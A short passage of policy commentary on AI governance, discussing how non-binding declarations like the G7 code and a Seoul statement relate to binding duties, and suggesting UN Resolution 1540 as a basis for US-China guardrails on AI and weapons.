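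Non-binding texts matter too. The people who wrote the binding duties needed definitions, and some of those came from declarations. Duties can also disappear quickly, as the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order did when his successor revoked the order. The voluntary G7 code is still available for drafters to quote.

The Seoul sentence is of limited use as a precedent for American and Chinese officials because China never agreed to it. If they include weapons in the guardrails that Trump announced, Resolution 1540 would be a safer place to start because it already binds both countries.
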